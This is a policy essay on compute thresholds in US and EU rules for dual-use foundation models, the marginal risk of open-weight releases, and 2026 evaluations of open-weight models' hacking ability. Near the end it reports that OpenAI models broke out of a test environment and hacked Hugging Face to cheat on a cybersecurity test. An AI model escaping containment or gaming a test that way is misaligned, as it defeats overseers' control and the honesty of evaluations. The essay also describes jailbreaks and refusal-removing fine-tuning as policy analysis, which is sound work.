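The Biden administration's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports, and told the Secretary to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. Until the Secretary did so, section 4.2(b) applied the requirement to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequences.

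A separate duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models on it. Under the interim test, the cluster had to meet the speed threshold of 10^20 operations per second, and its machines had to be in a single data centre and linked at more than 100 gigabits per second.

The definition in section 3(k) depends on what a model can do, or could easily do after modification, while the duty in section 4.2(b) depends on how much computation the developer used to train it. A model can meet either test without meeting the other. Training a dangerous model with 70 billion parameters might take far fewer operations than the threshold of 10^26, while training a huge model with no dangerous skill could take more. The interim rule covered "any model" above the threshold, whether or not it met the definition.

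Using training compute as a stand-in makes some sense for planned models, because nobody can measure their abilities yet, but the company knows roughly how much compute it has paid for. Heavy compute use is then a reason to ask questions, and the answers may show whether the model is dangerous.

Section 4.2(b) only required the report, but section 4.2(c), on foreign customers of American cloud companies, presumed a capability from the compute. Until the Secretary chose a better test, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a large cluster "shall be considered to have potential capabilities" for malicious cyber activity.

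### What 10^26 operations amounts to

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. It also undercounts reinforcement learning, in which the model must generate attempts before learning from them. Neither omission matters much when the result is many times below a threshold.

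Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about one-sixteenth of the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, although the model easily exceeds the definition's minimum parameter count. Its developer would have had to train it on about 238 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

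Now suppose that someone fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens, which is a lot of text for a job like removing refusals:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

The fine-tuning used 1/15,000 of the compute of the original training and about 1/240,000 of the threshold. A cluster running at the order's limit of 10^20 operations per second would finish it in about four seconds. If a rule adds the fine-tuning to the original training, the total still rounds to 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

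The experiments on adding missing skills used similarly small fractions of the original training, about 1/1,800 for the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* and less than half a per cent for the largest protein model. The results depended mostly on the data, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

Models trained with the same amount of compute can also have different parameter counts, because developers choose how much data to use. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed computing budget. At that ratio, a model needs roughly 900 billion parameters to reach 10^26 operations. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent open-weight language models have used about 20 times that much data per parameter. At the higher ratio, a model needs only about 200 billion parameters to reach 10^26 operations.

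The formula for training compute uses only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, so Mixtral 8x7B counts as a much smaller model for compute than for the minimum size requirement.

A fixed threshold also becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year. The Secretary could have lowered the threshold in response, but that would have covered more companies, including many with harmless models.

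### How the Commerce Department proposed to join the two

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, which also surveys American industry, was given the job of turning section 4.2 into a regulation. On 26 January 2024, it first sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. On 11 September, it published a proposal for regular reporting.

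BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and security software increasingly depend on AI models, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and how reliable and well protected they were. It also wanted warning of how adversaries might use them. This legal basis helps explain why the duty was limited to reporting.

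In the proposed text, available on govinfo, BIS copied the definition from section 3(k), including the modification clause and the safeguards sentence. But the wording of the rule would require a company to notify BIS of "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations", whether or not the model met that definition. The proposal's introduction describes a narrower duty, covering only dual-use foundation models that also meet the technical conditions.

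Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of large training runs planned for the next six months. The definition would have mattered only at the next stage, when BIS sent questions about any dual-use foundation models. The questions would have covered the topics listed in the order, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS could also have asked for other safety information, which could have included how easily outsiders might modify a model, but it didn't propose to make that a standard question.

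The proposal defined how to count operations more precisely than the order did. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting the pair as one. BIS also dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, and raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left biological models to a separate survey.

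"Training" included fine-tuning, so a sufficiently large fine-tuning run would have triggered the duty by itself. It is less clear whether a company had to add the compute used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which could mean all of a model's training or each stage separately. This makes no difference for the 70-billion-parameter model, because even the combined total is far below 10^26.

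BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed its thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". This kept the estimated burden low, at 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It also meant that in September 2024 the rule would have required reports on future models but almost none on the models people were already downloading and modifying.

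In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule before President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later administration could presumably use it to ask similar questions.

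### The export rule of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced much stricter controls under a different law. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) dealt mostly with exports of advanced chips, but it also added the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more to the export-control list, as ECCN 4E091. Sending those weights abroad would have required a licence, except for companies from the United States and 18 allied countries or territories that met security conditions.

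BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Compute was also practical to use because developers set a computing budget before they start training. BIS chose not to go below 10^26 because models under that level were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers. The threshold therefore partly reflected what BIS thought it could still control. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the threshold was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models at the time, so it affected no existing model.

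The notes to 4E091 contain the most careful American attempt to count later training. A developer had to count all training after the initial stage, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. A controlled model made abroad stayed controlled after someone fine-tuned or quantized it.

BIS also tried to account for distillation. If more than ten per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trains an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, a fifth of them unpublished answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's own training takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, but under this rule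 its total would be above 2 × 10^26.

This follows the source of a model's skill much better than a simple count does. But the ten per cent condition leaves a large gap. If the company trains the small model on ordinary text and then fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of the closed model's answers, those answers make up about 1/15,000 of the training, so the closed model's operations don't count. DeepSeek used this method for its distilled models, although its source model, R1, had public weights.

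BIS excluded any model whose weights the developer had published. A company could also download an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private without coming under 4E091, provided the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry on the control list is the operative text. The rule is also unclear about what the 25 per cent is a percentage of, because it refers to a "Note 2" and the entry has two notes with that number. Perkins Coie reads it as a percentage of the model's total training operations.

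This allowance had little practical effect when BIS wrote it. A derived model still had to reach 10^26 operations in total before 4E091 could apply, and anyone who started from an open-weight model below 7.5 × 10^25 would have added more than 2.5 × 10^25 by the time they reached that total. The allowance could therefore help only people who started from an open-weight model above 7.5 × 10^25. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26. The 70-billion-parameter model would have needed training on more than 220 trillion further tokens before its derivatives came under control.

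BIS had a similar limit for foreign data centres that it had approved to receive large numbers of American chips. These centres could not train a model covered by 4E091 outside the allied countries without permission, but they could fine-tune one with up to 25 per cent of its original training operations. For a model at the threshold, that allowance is about four times the operations used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. It would cover practically any fine-tuning, whether harmless or dangerous. The full conditions are in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws and policies.

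Whether a developer has published a model's weights is usually easy to establish, so exporters would have welcomed the test. But exempting published weights nearly reverses the modification clause, because it leaves out the models that outsiders can most easily change. BIS gave the ease of removing safeguards as one reason to control weights, but judged that for the time being the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks. Requiring a licence to export files that anyone can already download would also achieve nothing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions, above all the one for published weights, made 4E091 largely symbolic.

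Another exemption depended on capability. BIS excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model, since an adversary would have no reason to steal a model worse than one it could download. Officials would have had to compare models on widely used benchmarks, and exporters could have relied on guidance from BIS or on opinions from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. This test would have been less certain than a fixed number, and the threshold would have risen with each stronger open-weight release. By one of Epoch AI's measures, open-weight models trailed the best models by only about three months on average in 2025, so the control might soon have applied only to the newest closed models.

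The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Shortly before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and eventually replace the rule, and told officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). AGORA lists the rule as defunct.

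### Who answers for a modified model

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, addressed later training through the original developer's duties. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither these models nor their derivatives created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

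Under the bill, a copy of a covered model remained a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, and the original developer's duties extended to it. If the fine-tuning used at least that many operations and cost more than $10 million, the result became a new covered model and the person who fine-tuned it became its developer. The bill also required the original developer's testing to address the risks of modifications made after training.

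Of the rules compared here, SB 1047 came closest to the modification clause. It used compute to determine which developers had duties, but it also required those developers to consider what other people could do with the model, including with very cheap fine-tuning. This made it clear who was covered and left testing to settle the harder question of how easily a model could be modified. Open-weight developers disliked being responsible for changes they couldn't see or stop.

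The bill still did not cover any model below its threshold. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would have had no duties under it, however easily others could make that model dangerous. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, by the law firm Orrick, 2025). The Commission's indicator of such a difference is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model did.

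For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, or five trillion tokens of further training. Developers who modify a model often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it, the Commission lets them use a third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

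A proportional test suits models of very different sizes better than a single number does, and it spares the many small companies that adapt someone else's model. But it is a poor indicator of whether a modification meets the Commission's own standard. Removing a model's refusals could plausibly change its systemic risk significantly, yet it takes far less than a third of the original compute, so a person who does this to an open-weight model would not normally become a provider under the one-third test.

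### How far ordinary fine-tuning falls below the limits

The table compares the four limits on a single model that is large enough for all of them. Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters, all of them active, on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and then publishes the weights. The table shows how much further training someone else would have to do before each rule treated them or their version differently. For BIS's proposed reporting rule, the table counts the further training as a separate run.

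| Rule | Further training needed | Tokens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS reporting proposal, 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | About 17 trillion | The company notifies BIS |
| SB 1047, 2024 | At least 3 × 10^25, costing over $10 million | 5 trillion | The fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties |
| ECCN 4E091, 2025 | More than 3 × 10^25 (25 per cent) | 5 trillion | Exporting the new weights requires a licence, if they are unpublished |
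| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | More than 4 × 10^25 (one third) | About 7 trillion | The modifier becomes a provider |

Fine-tuning this model on one billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 operations, which is 5,000 times below the lowest of these limits. In effect, all four limits identify companies that do a large part of the work of building a new model. They are reasonable for that purpose, since such a company has the money and staff to take on a developer's duties.

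Lower compute limits still wouldn't separate dangerous modifications from harmless ones. A limit low enough to cover fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals would also cover a hospital adapting a model to its own records, and thousands of similar projects. Fine-tuning a model on a billion tokens of tax law takes the same number of operations as fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of virology. To tell the two apart, a regulator has to look at the data or test the resulting model, and nobody can do that for every copy of an open-weight model. The remaining option is to test, before release, how fine-tuning with little compute could change the original model, as SB 1047 would have required of the largest developers.

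## Marginal risk and the Commerce Department's 2024 report on open weights

A pre-release test might show that a skilled engineer could easily make a model dangerous. The model would then meet the definition in section 3(k), but publishing its weights might still do little harm, because attackers may already have something equally useful. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and other tools already allow:

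marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, which is the baseline. Expected harm weighs each possible harm by its likelihood and severity. Nobody can calculate either amount precisely, so in practice people compare what an attacker could do with the model to what the same attacker could do without it.

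A model can meet the definition and still add little marginal risk. Suppose a company publishes a 70-billion-parameter model that is very good at hacking but refuses to do it, and an engineer can remove the refusals in an afternoon. That model meets the definition, but its release adds almost no risk if a competitor published an equally skilled model with equally weak refusals a month earlier.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI published in 2022, has only about a billion parameters, far below the definition's minimum size. Yet it let people make fake sexual images of real people with less skill or effort than before, on a home computer and without a company monitoring its use.

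### A framework from early 2024

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Anyone who says that open-weight models create a risk should work through six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
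3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Assess how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to examine earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation, voice cloning and biological weapons. They concluded that for most of these, the research was too incomplete to establish how much risk open-weight models added. Studies of biological weapons, for example, had shown that models could provide information about dangerous pathogens, but not that people learned more from a model than from the internet.

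They examined two cases in more detail. For automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. For fake intimate images, they thought open-weight models already added considerable risk and that good defences would be hard to build.

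These were judgements about the models of early 2024, and the one about hacking is now the most out of date. The procedure is still useful because it makes people name a baseline. But it doesn't specify how much added risk is too much, so two people could agree on every step and still disagree about whether to publish.

### How NTIA chose its baselines

Biden commissioned a report from NTIA that had to describe the risks and benefits of open-weight models and recommend policies on them. NTIA held two public events and collected written comments. Most commenters who discussed the method supported analyzing marginal risk, and NTIA did so in its July 2024 report.

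It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones.
- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including search engines and AI models with fewer than ten billion parameters.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the open-weight models that people can already download.

NTIA added the last condition because a restriction works best on models that haven't been released yet. It said this condition matters mainly for policies that would restrict weights. Other policies, such as helping hospitals defend their networks, could reasonably address the risk from models that are already public.

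Because NTIA uses small models as a baseline, the marginal risk of a large model falls as small models improve, even though nobody is any safer. NTIA was probably just trying to isolate the class of models that Biden had asked about, but its definition means that marginal risk can be low while total risk is high and rising.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. With open weights, researchers who don't have their own model can study vulnerabilities and safety, and security teams can rehearse attacks with the tools their opponents might use. Any skill a model has at attacking software can also help defenders find flaws, although NTIA noted that many developers do their most effective defensive research in-house.

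### What NTIA concluded about weapons, hacking and fine-tuning

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could already find on the internet. It thought this could change with models that reason better over many steps, or that learn from confidential or carefully selected data. It also pointed out that information may not be the main obstacle, because someone still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

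NTIA was less definite about hacking. It expected the effect to depend on the type of attack and the attacker's skill, and thought phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term risk. Attackers could already download free tools such as Metasploit, a standard package for testing and exploiting weaknesses, and some might keep using them rather than learn a new method.

NTIA saw fine-tuning as a reason why open-weight models might be riskier than closed ones. It thought modifying an open-weight model for hacking might be more practical than getting round a closed model's safeguards. A closed model's developer can also mix data that preserves refusals into a customer's fine-tuning, but this doesn't work reliably once the weights are public.

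But NTIA didn't estimate how much more dangerous fine-tuning could make any particular model. It listed the difference between jailbreaking a closed model and modifying an open one as a subject for further research, along with the effects of model size and the attacker's expertise. The report therefore left the central question of the modification clause largely unanswered, even though that clause defined which models NTIA was to study.

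### Three options and a plan to wait

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence available in July 2024 could not definitively show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

The plan had three stages. First, the government would collect evidence by doing and funding research, encouraging standards and, if appropriate, requiring audits and disclosures. This would cover closed models too, because their abilities are an early sign of what open-weight models may soon do. NTIA also wanted officials to develop indicators and thresholds for particular risks.

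Next, officials would evaluate the evidence. This would include measuring how long open-weight models took to match leading closed ones, and keeping enough experts in government to interpret the results. If the risk grew, the government could restrict access to certain models or take other measures.

This was a sensible response to weak evidence, but it left the decision for later, and NTIA set no level of risk that would trigger a restriction. "Definitively" is also a demanding standard, and a government that waits for such evidence may get it only after a model has done serious damage.

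### How far open-weight models trail in 2026

The government kept collecting evidence after President Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, a role in evaluating foreign models, and CAISI's results now include the time lag NTIA wanted to track. The motive has shifted towards competition with China. When NIST announced in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as proof that "American AI dominates".

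Chinese companies have led open-weight releases since then. In November 2025 CAISI rated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring. It then evaluated Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which it judged was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from many tests into one scale, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks (odds of one to one), a model 400 points ahead would solve about 91 per cent (ten to one). CAISI can then find an earlier closed model with a similar score and use the time between the two releases as a rough measure of how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models.

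The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Epoch AI have each made their own estimate for hacking. Epoch AI's estimate is in Barry's analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Skill | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
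| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. Barry's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3 doesn't clearly continue that trend, but it comes from a different set of tests. CAISI and Anthropic both have some interest in the results of these comparisons, but UK AISI and Epoch AI have less at stake in an American lead, and their figures are similar to CAISI's.

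A figure in months also hides large differences between skills. On the vetted subset of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2's score was little more than a third of Mythos Preview's. GPQA is now too easy to separate the best models, and ExploitBench is closer to what section 3(k) covers.

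Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading closed models. It did not gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so the results show a threat to small, badly protected networks more than to well-defended ones.

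Z.AI's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, was a bigger step. Irregular, a security company, tested it in 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three scenarios at least once and refused none, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, about eight months earlier.

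Separate tests required GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. It drew on memorised code in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so its score on such tests may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar software. Closed models also draw on memorised code, and it is therefore unclear whether correcting for this would widen or narrow the gap.

The conclusions that NTIA and Kapoor and colleagues reached about hacking no longer apply to these models. Both compared early open-weight models with fuzzers and free hacking tools, and neither kind of tool can plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The 2026 tests provide much less evidence about biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

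### Small steps that add up

Critics of marginal risk object that the baseline rises with every release. Each release is measured against the risk left by the previous one, so small increases can add up to a very large one. Suppose officials would block any release that adds more than five points on some scale of risk. They would allow ten releases that add four points each, even though together these would raise the risk by 40 points.

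GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within about two months of one another. When releases are this frequent, a developer can always compare its model with last month's. The problem is worse if two companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can correctly say that withholding its own model would change very little, because the other will be available anyway.

Defenders of the method can reply that blocking GLM-5.3 would not have removed GLM-5.2 from anyone's computer, so the benefit of that single decision is limited to the difference in risk between the two models. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another unsafe model.

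The reply works for one release but not for a policy covering a series of releases. Officials could keep two baselines. They would use the current one to judge what a particular restriction would achieve, and a fixed one, such as what attackers could do in July 2024, to judge how much the total risk has grown. Only the fixed baseline would show the 40-point rise, and it would also be more useful for deciding how much to spend on defence.

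### Evidence that arrives too late

NTIA also acknowledged a second problem, that most research on open-weight models uses models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may arrive too late to do any good. It hoped that leading closed models would provide some warning.

In 2026, a restricted model did give some warning of capabilities that other developers would soon reach. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it expected other developers to catch up. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 came out about four months later. That is enough time to fix a lot of software, but it is short for passing a law.

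Developers can also offer a hosted model before publishing its weights, which leaves time for tests. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out.

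A week or two may be enough to run automated tests on the model as released, but it is probably too short to try to make the model dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but tested the model with its trained refusals intact, and it described the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

GLM-5.3 shows how much such a test can miss. Z.AI's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training that follows the initial broad stage. Both models have the same base, but GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on tests of exploiting security flaws. Z.AI also found that GLM-5.3's hacking skill grew faster than expected. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had a model that further training could make far more dangerous.

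A test of GLM-5.2 as released would have underestimated what a well-equipped group could make from it within two months, though this doesn't prove that the change would have been easy for an outsider.

Evidence of actual harm takes even longer to appear. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that calls to ban open-weight models look weaker because nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. The lack of a publicly linked attack counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about the longer term because barely more than a month had passed and attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no records with its developer.

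### When the closed model's safeguards fail

Any comparison with closed models depends on whether the closed models' safeguards work. An open-weight model that is six months behind adds little if an attacker can easily get a closed model to help with hacking, but it may be the best model the attacker can use if the closed model's safeguards hold.

The capability tests don't settle this, because evaluators switched off the filters and other outer safeguards on the American models. The scores therefore compare the models' skills, not the help an ordinary customer could get. For example, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, most attackers couldn't use it, so its existence did little to raise their baseline.

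Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which sells closed models, chose the attacks, and a more determined attacker might have done better against Claude. But CAISI also found gaps in the safeguards of an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused to build working exploits when CAISI's request had no such purpose.

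Open weights can also make closed models less secure. NTIA noted that attackers can experiment freely on an open-weight model and may find attacks that also work on closed models, because the two share some properties. A comparison of open and closed models that treats the closed model's safeguards as fixed would leave out this part of the risk.

An "uplift" study would come much closer to measuring marginal risk than a comparison of test scores does. Researchers would give three comparable groups the same task and compare their results. One group would use an open-weight model without its refusals, another a closed model with its normal safeguards, and the third only a search engine. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift from advanced AI.

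## The case for restricting open-weight release, and the objections

Even a good uplift study would only measure the risk of publishing a model's weights. Officials would still have to decide whether to stop the developer from publishing them. The argument for stopping it goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone can alter a model once its weights are public.
2. Nobody can undo the release.
3. No developer can test every alteration beforehand.
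4. Some alterations could cause grave harm.
5. So developers should not freely release models that meet the definition.

The word "freely" leaves room for restrictions ranging from a licence or a compulsory delay for testing to an outright ban. Biden did not draw this conclusion in the 2023 order. Section 4.6 mentions both security risks and substantial benefits to innovation from public weights. Biden asked NTIA only for recommendations, and it recommended monitoring. Someone can therefore agree that a model meets section 3(k) and still think its developer should publish it.

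The four premises also aren't enough to establish the conclusion without two further assumptions, that a restriction would prevent much of the harm and that its drawbacks would be smaller than the harm it prevents. Most of the serious disagreement is about these two assumptions.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim that anyone can alter an open-weight model is too strong. Removing refusals is easy, but OpenAI's team could not make gpt-oss highly capable at hacking, and a skill that a developer has filtered out can be hard to restore when good data is scarce. The usual reply, that one skilled engineer is enough because everyone else can download the altered copy, holds for refusals but not for skills that even a strong team can't add. So the argument supports restricting only models that someone could make dangerous without enormous effort, which is roughly the limit that "easily"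 sets in the modification clause.

Özcan and colleagues treat it as one of the basic facts about open weights that they cannot be recalled. Opponents can answer that hosting sites can remove a model, that the largest models need expensive machines, and that most users stop using a model within a year. But people who want a model for an attack are the least likely to delete their copies.

Withholding a model can also have lasting effects. If American companies build their products on foreign models in the meantime, switching back may be slow and expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares this to how American carriers kept buying cheap equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE despite official warnings in 2012. Still, a developer who waits six months keeps the option to publish, which can't be undone once taken. This is a good argument for a short delay, but a weaker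 one for a permanent ban.

A developer can't test everything others might do with a model, but that argument would also count against selling cars and compilers. The law normally asks manufacturers for reasonable care, not certainty. A serious attempt to make a model dangerous also gives some information about what weaker attackers could do. But test results go out of date, as Z.AI's rapid improvement of GLM-5.2 showed, while the released weights remain available. A developer can leave a margin for later improvements but has to guess how large it should be.

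Nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by early October. Supporters of restriction can point instead to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, notes that OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and expects open-weight models to be capable of similar hacking before long. The incident is good evidence of what a model without safeguards can do, but weaker evidence about any particular open-weight model, because OpenAI was using its best public model together with an even more capable unreleased one.

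The assumption that a restriction would prevent the harm is the hardest to defend, because American law can't stop Z.AI or Moonshot AI from publishing model weights in China. An August 2026 essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would shift worldwide adoption of open AI towards Chinese models. A supporter can reply that holding back a model well ahead of the others gives defenders some months to prepare.

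That reply is fair when the model is more capable than any other public model. If an equally capable Chinese model is already public, restricting an American one does very little for safety. Chinese companies currently publish the strongest open-weight models, so the argument is strongest for the releases that Washington has the least power to prevent.

### Who should answer for a modified copy

Some people would rather allow release and hold someone responsible for any harm. Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses to help with hacking. An engineer removes the refusals and posts the new version on a hosting site. A criminal then rents machines from a cloud company, runs the altered model and breaks into a hospital's network. The criminal is to blame, but may be abroad and unable to pay for the damage.

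The original developer knows the most about the model, chose to publish it, and probably has the most money. But the developer can't see or stop what people do with their copies. If developers were permanently liable for every alteration, few universities or small companies could risk publishing a capable model.

A common compromise is to hold developers responsible only for modifications they could have foreseen. Product-liability law in many American states takes a similar approach when someone changes a product after its sale. Developers can foresee that people will remove a model's refusals, since this happens to almost every popular open-weight model, but they are much less able to foresee a modification that depends on a dataset nobody had thought of at release.

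The engineer who removed the refusals is more directly to blame, at least if the engineer knew what the new version could do. But people who fine-tune models don't always know. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training examples can weaken a model's safeguards, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records might make it less safe by accident. It would be harsh to treat the hospital like someone who advertises a model with no refusals. And engineers who remove refusals deliberately can easily post their work under a false name.

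*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to act. This is more convincing for cloud companies that run the models, since they can watch for abuse and close accounts, than for sites that only distribute the files. Those sites can remove an altered version, but they can't see what happens to downloaded copies.

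In 2025 the White House considered a strict form of host liability, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Under a possible executive order, American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. No host can guarantee that, so most would probably have stopped offering the models. A milder rule would require hosts to act once someone reports a dangerous version, much as copyright law requires sites to remove infringing files when notified.

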